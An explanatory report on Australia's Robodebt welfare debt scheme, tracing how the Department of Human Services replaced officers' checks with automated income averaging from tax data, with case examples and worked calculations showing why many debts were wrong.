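# Robodebt: how Australia removed human checks from welfare debt decisions

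## What was Robodebt, and how were welfare overpayments checked before it?

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which the Australian government raised debts against current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The government took the income total that an employer had reported to the tax office, usually for a year or a stated period of work, divided it evenly over the fortnights in that period, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. If that made someone look overpaid, and the person did not prove otherwise, the government demanded the money back. The government had matched welfare records against tax records before 2015, but an officer would normally find out what the person had really earned before deciding that there was a debt, whereas Robodebt left the recipient to establish this.

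The idea for Robodebt came from inside the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, and the government adopted it in the May 2015 Budget to save money. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints a later public inquiry's overview of these events. The first plan covered the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and two later budget statements extended it to 2017–18. DHS ran pilots in 2015, had staff process cases by hand under the new rules for a year, and then moved the process online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week. By the new year the press was full of reports of people with plainly wrong debts, many of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector.

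The scheme still ran for almost three more years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts on that data alone, and refunds followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six and none by the other four.

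Counts of the people affected differ because they cover different groups. The Royal Commission's figure of about 381,000 covers people who received refunds. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a July 2023 statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, refers to more than 500,000 "victims". The two figures need not conflict, since the government had nothing to refund to people who had not yet paid and only had to cancel their debts.

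Robodebt is an unofficial name. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a Services Australia guide for its staff, uses the formal title Income Compliance Program and lists four versions of the programme.

| Version | Period | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Intervention Process | Pilots from early 2015, wider use from July 2015 | Officers handled the cases but no longer asked employers for pay records |
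| Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) | July 2016 to February 2017 | About 1,000 cases at first, full release in September 2016 |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 to September 2018 | Redesigned letters and screens |
| Check and Update Past Income | From September 2018 | Last version; debts based on averaged tax data alone stopped in November 2019 |

Sources disagree about when Robodebt began and ended. Services Australia dates its start from the pilots, while the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* gives July 2015 to November 2019. The Prime Minister's statement puts the end in 2020. November 2019 is the more useful end date for following how officials made decisions, because the method changed then, and 2020 mostly involved unwinding existing debts.

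### The departments and the tax office

Two federal departments ran the welfare system. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid people, answered their calls and pursued overpayments, under the Centrelink name. In early 2015, Scott Morrison was Minister for Social Services and Marise Payne was Minister for Human Services. The officials who designed Robodebt worked at DHS, while DSS was responsible for the law it had to comply with.

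In October 2014 the heads of both departments signed an agreement to work together "seamlessly", share responsibility for outcomes and take a common approach to advising the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission observed that their cooperation on this proposal fell short of what the agreement envisaged. DHS became Services Australia on 29 May 2019 and an executive agency on 1 February 2020, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

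The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied the income figures but had no say in whether anyone owed Centrelink money. Employers tell the ATO how much they have paid each employee, and officials call these totals PAYG ("pay as you go") data, after the income tax system. DHS sent the ATO its recipients' identity details, and the ATO sent back income data only where it was highly confident that it had found the same person. This account comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter of a Senate committee's 2017 report on the scheme. The ATO told the committee that its processes had not changed when the online system was introduced.

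Both before and during Robodebt, a recipient who disputed a debt could ask an authorised review officer, who was also a DHS employee, to reconsider the decision. The recipient could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), an independent body that could review the whole case afresh and substitute its own decision. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT in 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated complaints about federal agencies and could recommend changes but not order them.

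### Why the fortnight matters

Centrelink pays income support each fortnight and assesses recipients' income for the same period, using the earnings they report. Earnings up to a threshold do not reduce the payment. Above the threshold, the payment falls as earnings rise, at a rate that depends on the person's circumstances. The test counts income that the person "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight.

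As an example with invented numbers, suppose the full payment is $500 a fortnight, the threshold is $100, and each dollar earned above the threshold reduces the payment by 50 cents. A person who earns nothing in a fortnight gets $500, one who earns $500 gets $300, and one who earns $1,100 or more gets nothing. A casual worker's earnings could vary this much within six weeks.

According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the test is fortnightly so that it supports people when they are really in need. Somebody who earns little or nothing in a given fortnight gets help then. Two people with the same yearly earnings can therefore have quite different entitlements, and nobody can work out either person's entitlement from the yearly figure alone.

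People can also easily make honest mistakes under the test. Employers' pay periods often straddle two Centrelink fortnights, and people with irregular shifts have to work out which earnings belong to which fortnight. The Royal Commission accepted that inaccuracies could be hard to avoid. Overpayments therefore did happen, and DHS had a legitimate reason to look for them.

### From a data match to a decision

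DHS had done some form of data matching since 1991, and had matched PAYG data since 2004. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), describes step by step the older procedure for following up those matches. It began by comparing the total earnings that employers had reported for a person with the total that the person had declared to Centrelink. Any difference was a discrepancy.

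A discrepancy was only a reason to look into a case. Someone might work from July to December, lose the job, and go on benefits in January. The tax record for that financial year would show six months of wages and the Centrelink record would show none, but the person would have done nothing wrong, because they earned those wages before Centrelink started paying them.

The matches produced far more discrepancies than DHS could examine, roughly 300,000 a year according to Glenn. DHS used a risk matrix to score how likely each one was to involve non-compliance, then investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones. It left the rest alone because manual investigation cost too much. The Royal Commission also reports about 20,000 files a year, and adds that DHS chose those most likely to involve overpayment and with the largest discrepancies.

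Jan Bailey, a DHS manager, gave different numbers in an internal email of 12 November 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes. Bailey wrote of 260,000 customers with matches for 2013–14 and of resources to process approximately 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews that year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Bailey was counting customers in a single year and describing current capacity, while Glenn was counting discrepancies and describing usual practice. According to another DHS analysis from October 2014, the number of matches had been falling from year to year, which may explain part of the difference. On Glenn's numbers officers looked at about one discrepancy in fifteen, and on Bailey's at about one in nine.

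DHS allocated each selected file to a compliance officer. The officer read the information Centrelink already held, then contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. The Senate committee describes contact by letter and by phone. If an overpayment still looked possible, the officer sent a formal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 requiring payslips or other documents. A current recipient who ignored the notice risked having payments suspended or cancelled, while a former recipient risked up to 12 months in prison unless he or she was unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse.

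If the documents did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer wrote to the employer. The same Act gave DHS the power to demand payroll records showing income for each fortnight. If the employer could not supply them, the officer could try other third parties. The power to demand records was the strongest tool in the process, and recipients did not have it. A former casual restaurant worker, for example, could only ask an old boss for pay records from three years earlier.

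Recipients also did some of the work under the old system. According to Glenn, DHS had always asked people to collect their own employment information during a review. One passage in the Senate committee's chapter describes officers going straight to the employer, but other evidence in the same chapter indicates that they contacted the recipient first. Under DHS's data-matching protocol of May 2004, staff were to give the recipient a chance to respond, and not to contact third parties if the answer was complete and accurate. Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary of DHS, told the senators that staff "always went to the individual first". If the person had trouble finding payslips, staff would discuss alternatives such as bank statements, and in some cases they contacted employers. DHS also said that it had sometimes contacted the employer even when the person had supplied records.

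Before 2015, recipients already had to provide evidence, but a missing payslip did not by itself produce a debt. When a recipient's evidence ran out, the officer kept making inquiries. DHS removed this safeguard for these cases on 1 July 2015, when, according to Glenn, its staff stopped asking employers for pay information to calculate debts. The Senate committee dated the change to November 2016, which is more than a year too late, as the online system was already sending letters in bulk by then.

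The officer entered the fortnightly figures into Multical, a DHS debt calculator that showed whether Centrelink had paid too much and in which fortnights. If it had, the officer raised a debt. The officer could also add a ten per cent recovery fee, but only if satisfied that the recipient had refused or failed to provide information about income, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare it, without reasonable excuse. DHS then sent the recipient an account and began its usual recovery process.

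In 2009–10, recipients or employers showed that Centrelink had paid the right amount in about 25.5 per cent of discrepancies, according to the Parliament of Australia. That percentage presumably covers only the discrepancies officers followed up, since nobody had asked the people involved about the others. If so, about one in four of the files that DHS had picked out as the most suspicious of the year contained no overpayment.

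### Averaging before Robodebt

Officers did sometimes average income in these years, and defenders of Robodebt later emphasised this. But DHS's guidelines, quoted by Glenn, let an officer spread an ATO total over the debt period only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information".

An internal DHS minute supports this. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch who helped develop the original idea for Robodebt, wrote it in June 2014. He wrote that, under departmental policy at the time, averaging matched data was suitable only as a last resort, when neither the customer nor a third party could supply the information. Ryman wanted that policy changed, and he was writing more than two years before DHS came under public attack for averaging, so he had little reason to make the existing rule sound stricter than it was.

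The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says the inquiry found that officers had averaged income relatively seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that gave some assurance of a reliable answer. The agreement mattered because dividing a yearly total by 26 to get a fortnightly income is a guess about how the person worked unless they have confirmed it. A shop assistant, for example, might confirm having worked the same hours every week of the year. The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023) reports that Tenille Collins, a DHS official who worked on the scheme's early design, told the Royal Commission that averaging in an earlier role had involved more checks with employers before recipients got notices about possible debts, and had never been done on such a scale.

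The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that averaging under the older practice had apparently led to few overestimates of income and even fewer complaints, if any. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy. Glenn noticed in 2017 that some people with grievances about the online system never made a formal complaint, and that DHS did not always record the concerns it did hear as complaints. There is no reason to think that earlier recipients were more likely to complain. The better argument for the older practice is the amount of checking that officers did before any averaging, which the Commission describes as labour-intensive work by experienced staff.

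### What only the officer could find out

A matched record linked a person to an employer, a sum of money and a period, but it did not reliably show when the person had worked. Employers had to report only an annual figure to the ATO, not dates of employment. In 2016, 49.1 per cent of the income records the ATO passed to DHS were for a full year, and the proportion had been similar in the previous five years. Some of those people will have worked all year. Others may have worked for a few months for an employer who gave no dates, and their records looked the same. An officer could tell them apart by asking the recipient or the employer.

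Even exact dates would not have shown how much the person earned in each fortnight, which was the one figure the income test used. Only payslips, payroll records or something equally specific could show that. A yearly total was least informative for the people most likely to work while on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the Royal Commission, made this point in an article for Austaxpolicy, noting that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours and that students' academic year does not match the tax year. A student who works full-time over the summer and hardly at all during term has an average fortnightly income unlike their actual income in almost every fortnight.

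Centrelink's own files sometimes already showed when a job had ended. The recipient might have reported it at the time, or DHS might have verified the end date with the employer years earlier. An officer who opened the file could see this information, which a comparison of two yearly totals could not show. Glenn later formally recommended that DHS check its own records whenever someone told it they had stopped working for a particular employer.

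The ten per cent fee depended on whether the recipient had lied, misread a payslip or reported a shift in the wrong fortnight. A gap between two totals couldn't show which of these had happened, but an officer who had spoken to the recipient had at least some basis for judging.

This work took time, which is why DHS reviewed so few cases. From 2010–11 it could store its matched data, so discrepancies that no officer had reviewed began to accumulate. In October 2014 its analysts counted 866,857 of them for the three financial years to 2012–13.

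## How did the automated system replace officers' checks?

DHS would have needed about 43 years to clear its 866,857 unreviewed matches at the 20,000 files a year that Glenn reports, or about 29 years at Jan Bailey's estimate of 30,000 a year. New matches also kept arriving. By Bailey's count, those for 2013–14 alone covered 260,000 customers.

In an email to Barry Sandison, a deputy secretary of DHS, on 12 November 2014, Bailey gave these figures as the reason for a new kind of review. DHS would calculate debts automatically from ATO data, without checking that data with employers. Bailey wrote in the email, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, that officers would continue to review the highest-risk cases in the old way. DHS would use the new method for everyone else, the people it had less reason to suspect.

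In April 2014, Jason Ryman, the compliance director, summed up the premise of a staff paper as "why do we need to seek additional verification" when the data came from a trusted third party. But the tax office's data did not show which fortnights a person had worked.

### Why the savings depended on removing staff

Mark Withnell, who was in charge of business integrity at DHS, replied to Bailey's email the same day, saying that savings over four years would "likely approach $1b". By January 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the draft brief for ministers put gross savings at $1.2 billion from 866,857 reviews, more than enough to pay for every other proposal in the brief. The proposal that went to Cabinet put savings at $1.1 billion, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government expected the whole Budget package to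 save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

The $1.1 billion averages about $1,270 per match. To review all the matches in four years, DHS would have needed to complete about 217,000 reviews a year, seven times what Bailey thought its officers could manage. It could have hired several times as many officers, but their wages would have come out of the $1,270, and some of their reviews would have found no debt.

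Withnell's draft brief described the existing reviews as a "staff intensive verification process". Andrew Whitecross, a DSS branch manager who was advising against the proposal, explained its appeal to a deputy secretary: DHS could raise debts without collecting fortnightly details or approaching employers, and the calculations would be simpler. The Royal Commission found that keeping recipients away from DHS staff was "vital to the anticipated savings".

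DHS eventually planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, nearly 40 times the old yearly number. According to Glenn, it expected to gain the efficiency by no longer requesting information from employers, sending letters automatically, moving most of the calculation online and having recipients enter their own details. Software and recipients each took over some of the work, but nobody took over the requests to employers, because recipients had no power to demand payroll records.

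The forecast also assumed that the backlog was full of uncollected debts. The Royal Commission objected that the files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money, and that the remaining files were less likely to lead to debts.

DHS's calculations would have made this hard to see. In November 2014 a project officer applied income averaging to 2010–11 records and calculated an overpayment in 94 per cent of cases, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Under the old process, 17 to 25.5 per cent of the discrepancies that DHS followed up had led to no debt. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the calculation also gave recipients no chance to explain, for example, that the job ended in November. A DHS document from December 2014 recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent, so staff had a figure for the method's effect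 before any minister saw the proposal.

DHS needed far more people than it had planned. The Royal Commission called the online component "an abject failure" and found that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to cope with enquiries. DHS had also overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its savings target.

### What happened after a data match

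Glenn was satisfied that DHS had not changed how it matched data or selected discrepancies. Software cleaned the ATO's records and ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in an employer's name. It then scored each discrepancy by its size and how long the person had spent on payments. Under the old process, an officer opened the highest-scoring files. From July 2016, DHS put all the remaining files into the OCI, starting with about 1,000. The next step in the OCI was an automatic letter.

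DHS sent the letter to the person's account on myGov, the federal government's online portal, or to the last address on file. It enclosed the ATO figures and gave the person 21 days to go online and "confirm" them, warning that it would otherwise update the person's record with those figures. Anyone without a myGov account had to create one before they could confirm the figures online.

If a recipient did not reply, the system could raise a debt without an officer's involvement. It generated a reminder after 14 days. When the new deadline passed, it divided the ATO income total evenly over the period the employer had reported, used the resulting averages to calculate the overpayment, and issued a debt notice, usually with a ten per cent fee added.

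One complainant to the Ombudsman, whom Glenn calls Ms G, had set up a myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and DHS sent its letters there. In October 2016, by her account a few days before she gave birth, she learned of a $2,914.20 debt for 2010–11. She emailed DHS in mid-November to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried once to contact her but failed. On 2 December DHS automatically referred the debt to a collection agency. After Ms G found payslips and an officer assessed them by hand, the debt fell to $610.07.

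Recipients who replied promptly could still be given a wrong debt. Many confirmed the annual income figure because it was correct, as DHS had asked them to, and the system then averaged it. Mr S, a casual security guard in 2011–12, told Glenn's office that he had claimed Newstart Allowance, an unemployment payment, only for periods when he had no work. He confirmed his income online on 22 October 2016 and received a letter the next day about a debt of $3,777.43. In January 2017, after he had supplied more detail about his earnings, DHS reduced the debt to zero.

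DHS said it would have used a fortnightly breakdown if Mr S had entered one, but he did not know he needed to. The Royal Commission found that people in his position got no warning that DHS would average the figure they confirmed. Yet DHS had foreseen the need for a warning. When DSS objected to averaging in January 2015, Ryman drafted a response saying that the first notice and the online process would both make clear that recipients could provide a fortnightly breakdown. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes this draft, which Withnell did not use.

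Recipients who disputed the figures could enter their own if they found the right screen. They had to declare that the information was correct, under a warning about criminal penalties. The system compared their entries with preset limits on what DHS would accept as reasonable. If the entries were within those limits, it recalculated the debt. Otherwise it logged an "error", and a compliance officer decided whether the case needed a manual assessment. The officer could fix the error and return the case to the system, or assess the evidence by hand and perhaps ask for payslips. If DHS still considered the figures unreasonable and the recipient couldn't support them, the system used the ATO's total.

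If a recipient accounted for only part of the income their employer had reported, the system averaged the rest across the remaining fortnights. In a hypothetical case, an employer has reported $13,000 for a full year, and the recipient has payslips for ten fortnights totalling $8,000. The system would spread the other $5,000 over the remaining sixteen fortnights, at $312.50 each, even if the person had earned all of it in two of them.

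People trying to dispute a figure could also accept it by mistake. Ms D, another complainant in Glenn's report, had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out how to enter fortnightly earnings from three casual jobs. She said she was only asked to confirm her employers and the yearly amounts. DHS recorded her answers as acceptance of the ATO information, and the system produced a debt of $2,203.24. She requested a reassessment online on 3 November 2016. She said she received a text message at two the next morning saying that DHS had reviewed the debt and upheld it. A specialist later went through her payslips and reduced the debt to $332.21.

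Once the system had produced a debt, the usual recovery process began. DHS deducted money from the payments of people still on benefits and required former recipients to enter a repayment arrangement. If former recipients didn't respond, DHS could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. The Royal Commission found that the debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount.

### The five differences from earlier practice

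The Royal Commission identified five significant differences between Robodebt and what DHS had done before. The table lists each difference and the check it removed.

| What changed | What officers had done before |
|---|---|
| DHS treated PAYG data as the primary source of income information and could raise a debt on it unconfirmed | Sought confirmation of earnings from the recipient or the employer |
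| Recipients had to contradict the ATO figure or face a debt | Read the file, spoke to the recipient and used legal powers to get employers' records |
| The system averaged income automatically unless it had accepted other information | Averaged only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement |
| DHS expected most cases to run entirely online | Decided in each case whether a debt existed |
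| DHS pursued several past years at once, going back about five years | Reviewed each year's strongest cases and left the rest |

Under the automated system, an employer's total in the PAYG data was enough to establish a debt. The Royal Commission regarded this as the major difference, and most of the others follow from it. Officers no longer needed to write to the employer for fortnightly figures, and they had little left to decide.

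Going back several years affected the evidence more than the procedure. Withnell's draft brief, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, said manual reviews often took place up to three years after the person became non-compliant. Officers doing those reviews could demand old payroll records, but under the OCI, recipients had to go back further without that power.

### How the burden of proof moved

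DHS described the change as a reduction in paperwork. In its draft proposals, it called this deregulation because customers and employers would have to supply fewer supporting documents. It later told Glenn that the OCI had substantially reduced the requirement for documentary evidence. The system did accept many entries without an upload, but Glenn pointed out that people generally still had to find their income records to know what to enter.

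Officials were more open in private about putting the burden on welfare recipients. Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, wrote in November 2014 that the idea was to notify people of a potential debt and "place the onus on the individual customer" to accept or challenge it. In DHS's January 2015 brief for ministers, ATO data was to be the default unless customers "want to, and are able to" provide something different. Both passages appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report.

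Many people wanted to provide payslips but couldn't. The first people to go through the OCI had received benefits between 2010 and 2014, so some needed payslips that were five or six years old. When DHS launched the system, its website told people to keep employment records for only six months, and the ATO required people with simple tax affairs to keep theirs for two years. DHS later changed its advice to keeping records indefinitely, but that was too late for anyone who had already thrown theirs away.

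Employers were often no help either. Some had closed, changed payroll systems or paid in cash. Glenn mentions people whose former employer was a relative or partner with whom the relationship had broken down or involved violence. According to the Royal Commission, others were embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

DHS had always accepted bank statements as a substitute when nothing better was available, but several complainants reported that staff would take only payslips. Statements could cost money to obtain, and they showed pay after tax, while the system asked for pay before tax. DHS did not add a calculator to convert after-tax pay to before-tax pay until February 2017.

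The case of Ms H shows how far the burden had moved to recipients. The ATO's data showed her working for one business throughout 2010–11, and the OCI averaged her income over the whole year, which contributed to a debt of $5,874.53. She told DHS she had left in November 2010, and uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, an officer told her this was her responsibility.

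A document on her file showed that Centrelink had already contacted the business on 6 December 2010 and confirmed that she had stopped working there on 26 November. DHS reduced the debt to zero in January 2017, after a collection agency had demanded the full amount. An officer who handled her case in November 2016 had also wrongly decided that she worked there all year, so staff were partly to blame. But under the old process, a review started with reading the file, and DHS accepted that several points in her case should have led to manual intervention.

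### Letters without a phone number

All of this assumed the letter reached the recipient. DHS used the postal address or myGov account it already held, although many of these people had left the benefits system years before. Ms B had received Newstart for six weeks in 2010–11 before starting a full-time job. In 2016, while she was overseas, DHS wrote to her at her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. By the time she returned to Australia, she had a debt of $1,441.64. A compliance officer reassessed it by hand and reduced it to $267.51.

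People who did get the letter could not easily speak to anyone about it. The Royal Commission found that DHS employees, after receiving advice on "behavioural insights", deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. DHS also told compliance officers to direct recipients online.

This departed from DHS's earlier plans. In the March 2014 paper that contained the first version of the idea, staff had proposed giving people an 1800 number to call if they wanted to discuss the data. The officer-run version of 2015–16 also gave people a number. In the OCI, DHS included the compliance team's number in the notice it sent after the system had calculated a debt, when a conversation could no longer prevent one.

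Recipients phoned anyway, but they called Centrelink's general lines, where the waits were longer and staff often didn't understand the system. Many had an instruction on their record for staff to refer them to their online account. A man Glenn calls Mr R said an employee told him he could not have an appointment and would have to use a computer unassisted if he visited an office. A week later, DHS helped him complete the review. He gave his details verbally and ended up with no debt.

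At a briefing on 6 January 2017, the Ombudsman's office recommended adding the number, and it appeared in the letters from 20 January. DHS first printed it in bold on the front page, then moved it to the back page in ordinary type in the February redesign.

Glenn accepted that DHS could reasonably ask people to explain a discrepancy. But he thought it neither reasonable nor fair to make them responsible for obtaining evidence from several years ago, or evidence they had no means of getting, when DHS had legal powers that they lacked. Under the OCI, the recipient bore the risk when the information was incomplete, and Glenn suggested that DHS reconsider who should bear it.

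### What the 2015 pilots had shown

DHS had good evidence from a two-phase pilot in 2015, which Glenn describes, that many people would not respond. The first phase involved 1,000 people from a random sample of customers with debts for 2010–11. Staff at one site averaged each person's earnings before contacting them, while staff at the other did the calculation during the call. The second phase took 1,600 people from a range of risk categories across the three years to 2012–13. Contact centre staff calculated most debts while the person was on the phone and passed the harder cases to a processing team. DHS also wanted to test its new letter and see whether people would accept the ATO's figures.

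About 40 per cent of the people contacted DHS after the first letter. Half of those chose to go ahead with the ATO data. Overall, 69.6 per cent of the interventions ended in a debt, and the average debt was $2,546.21.

The Royal Commission concluded from the 40 per cent response rate that DHS could reasonably have expected most recipients to end up with automatic, averaged debts. At that rate, about 60 per cent of cases would go through without a reply. Some of those recipients would not have received the letter, some would not have understood what to do, and some would have thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over.

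The position was arguably worse than that, because if half of those who made contact also accepted the ATO data, only about one person in five gave DHS any other information. The other four-fifths of cases rested on the ATO data. These people could also speak to staff, which the OCI was meant to make unnecessary.

Only 45 people in the pilot appealed, about two per cent, which was below the normal rate. This was weak evidence that the debts were correct, because people who never saw the letter were unlikely to appeal promptly, and people who had accepted the ATO figure did not necessarily know what was wrong with it. By the time DHS wrote up the pilot, authorised review officers had finished eight of the appeals. They changed the debt in five and set it aside in two, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they were a reason to examine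 more.

The full system's results were close to what the pilot suggested. According to DHS figures cited by the Royal Commission, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those subject to the OCI, had debts that relied on averaging by 27 January 2017. These figures imply a base of about 131,000 people. DHS had sent OCI debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, so the base is probably people with a debt or a completed review, not everyone who had received a letter. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* gives a Senate committee's wider count of at least 200,000 people affected between November 2016 and March 2017.

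### Full release without user testing

DHS planned to release the whole system on 1 July 2016 but postponed this until September, after the trial with about 1,000 cases. It then began sending 20,000 notifications a week, the number of files its officers used to investigate in a year.

The Royal Commission found that nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the officer-run version before this happened. DHS's final report on the pilot is dated 25 August 2015, three months after the government announced the measure in the Budget. The pilot also could not have shown whether people would manage to use the online system, because participants had dealt with staff.

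No one had tested the screens with recipients either. DHS had scheduled this testing for 2017, after the system would have processed many thousands of people. Glenn found that DHS had not consulted the Digital Transformation Office, the federal body that helped agencies put services online. The Ombudsman's office had warned in September 2015 that moving Centrelink customers to self-service often led to more contact with staff, as people tried to get access or fix problems. DHS still underestimated how many people would need help.

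The Department of Human Services released the system with known faults. According to the Royal Commission, the software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it mishandled certain allowances and payments. Recipients had trouble uploading information, and the whole platform sometimes went down. Compliance officers also struggled with the system.

The system could also count the same wages twice if it failed to match two names for one employer, such as when a recipient had reported working for "Maccas" and the ATO had the company's proper name. Before July 2016, according to Glenn, an officer could resolve the mismatch by looking up the business number or speaking to the recipient.

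DHS first carried out thorough user testing in February 2017, after months of complaints and press coverage. It worked with the Digital Transformation Agency, whose predecessor it had not consulted, and tested the redesign with 26 customers. The new version no longer required a myGov account. Letters now came by registered post, and people had 28 days from receipt to respond. If they ignored two reminders, DHS would try to phone them. Anyone who disputed part of the assessment would go to a compliance officer.

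Glenn thought the redesigned system was easier to use. But DHS had not resumed routinely asking employers for records, and it still averaged the income of people who did not respond or who simply accepted the ATO's figure.

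## Why were the averaged debts wrong and unlawful?

Income averaging, which DHS kept through every redesign of Robodebt, began with a division:

averaged fortnightly income = employer's total ÷ number of fortnights in the period

For each fortnight a person received benefits, the system used the averaged income to calculate what Centrelink should have paid, then compared this with what Centrelink had paid. The overpayments it found became the debt.

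Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* (2016) gives the rates at which income reduced payments from 20 September to 31 December 2016, when DHS was sending OCI letters in bulk. For a single person without children on Newstart Allowance, they were:

| Income in the fortnight | Reduction in the payment |
|---|---|
| Up to $104 | None |
| $104 to $254 | 50 cents for each dollar above $104 |
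| Above $254 | $75, plus 60 cents for each dollar above $254 |
| $1,024.84 or more | The whole payment |

The $75 is the reduction on the $150 between the two thresholds. So for income between $254 and the cut-out point:

reduction = $75 + 0.60 × (income − $254)

At the cut-out point this comes to about $537.50, so the full fortnightly payment must have been about that much. The examples below apply these rates to a whole year, although a real assessment would use the rates in force at the time. They also leave out Working Credit, an allowance that let people who had recently earned little keep more of their benefit when they found work.

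Suppose someone earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on Newstart with no earnings. The person correctly reports zero income each fortnight on Newstart, so Centrelink pays the right amount and the person owes nothing.

The employer reports $20,800 for the financial year. The system divides this by 26 to get $800 a fortnight, which reduces the benefit by $75 + 0.60 × $546, or $402.60. Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, the system calculates a debt of $5,233.80, and the ten per cent penalty raises it to $5,757.18. This person was entitled to all of the roughly $6,990 they received in benefits, but DHS would demand more than four-fifths of it back.

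The system wrongly treated $10,400 in wages as though the person had earned them while unemployed. If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the system would have averaged the wages over only the first 13 fortnights, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to report those dates.

### When averaging made a debt too small

The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) quotes Glenn's finding that averaging gave some recipients with fluctuating incomes a more favourable result.

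For example, someone on Newstart earns nothing in one fortnight and $208 in the next, and does not declare the $208. The true overpayment is $52, half of what they earned above the $104 threshold in the second fortnight. Averaging puts $104 in each fortnight, which produces no debt because the first fortnight's unused allowance is in effect carried into the second.

The same thing happens at $254, where the rate rises from 50 to 60 cents. Up to the cut-out point, each further dollar of income reduces the payment by at least as much as the one before. The reduction is therefore a convex function of income, and by Jensen's inequality, the reduction on an average income is never greater than the average of the reductions for each fortnight. So if a person was on benefits for the whole period and never earned more than the cut-out, averaging could only leave the total debt unchanged or make it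 smaller. This assumes that DHS offset any fortnights in which averaging made the person look underpaid.

Above the cut-out, the effect reverses, because further earnings cannot reduce a payment that has already fallen to zero. If the same person had earned $2,000 in the second fortnight and not declared it, the true overpayment would be one full payment, $537.50. Averaging puts $1,000 in each fortnight, which reduces each payment by $522.60 and produces a debt of $1,045.20.

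The biggest errors came from income earned outside the benefit period. Averaging tended to inflate the debt when a person earned more per fortnight off benefits than on them, because it counted some of those outside wages as income earned on benefits. It tended to shrink the debt when the person earned more while on benefits. People often claim unemployment benefits because they have lost work, so inflated debts were probably common.

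DHS's method of choosing cases made this more likely, because wages earned before a claim were enough to create a discrepancy. The method therefore selected people who had declared everything correctly, like the worker in the first example, as well as people who had failed to declare income.

### What the evidence of error shows

There seems to be no reliable count of how many averaged debts were wrong. The government cancelled the debts in 2020 without first working out what each person had really owed.

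DHS's own calculations from 2014 are limited evidence of how accurate averaging was. Averaging produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of the 2010–11 cases in its November analysis, but this only measures how often the formula produced a debt. The December finding that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent is more useful because it compares averaging with something else, but the errors in individual cases could still be much larger. Suppose one person owes $2,000 and averaging gives $1,000, while another owes nothing and averaging gives $1,261. Both debts are badly wrong, but the total rises by only 13 per cent.

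Individual cases show how large the errors could be. Five of the complainants Glenn described (Ms G, Mr S, Ms D, Ms H and Ms B) had debts totalling about $16,200. After DHS looked at their evidence, they owed a total of about $1,200. These cases cannot give an overall error rate, because they came from people who had complained and Glenn chose them to illustrate problems.

Peter Whiteford's expert report for the Royal Commission has the best general evidence, because it tests the assumption behind averaging. Whiteford used DSS data on people who received any of five payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Those payments accounted for around 91 per cent of the people whose discrepancies DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019. In a summary for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford gives the share of people with income whose income was stable over a financial year:

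| Payment | Share with stable income |
|---|---|
| Youth payments | Less than 3 per cent |
| Newstart and Austudy (a payment for older students) | Around 5 per cent |
| Parenting Payments | 5 to 10 per cent |

The variations were often large. Among people whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over $200. At the 60-cent rate, a $200 error in a fortnight's income changes the payment by $120.

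Many people also moved on and off benefits during the year. About 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, roughly 500,000 joined over the year, and 325,000 left. If someone worked before joining or after leaving, a yearly average mixed those wages with any they earned while on benefits.

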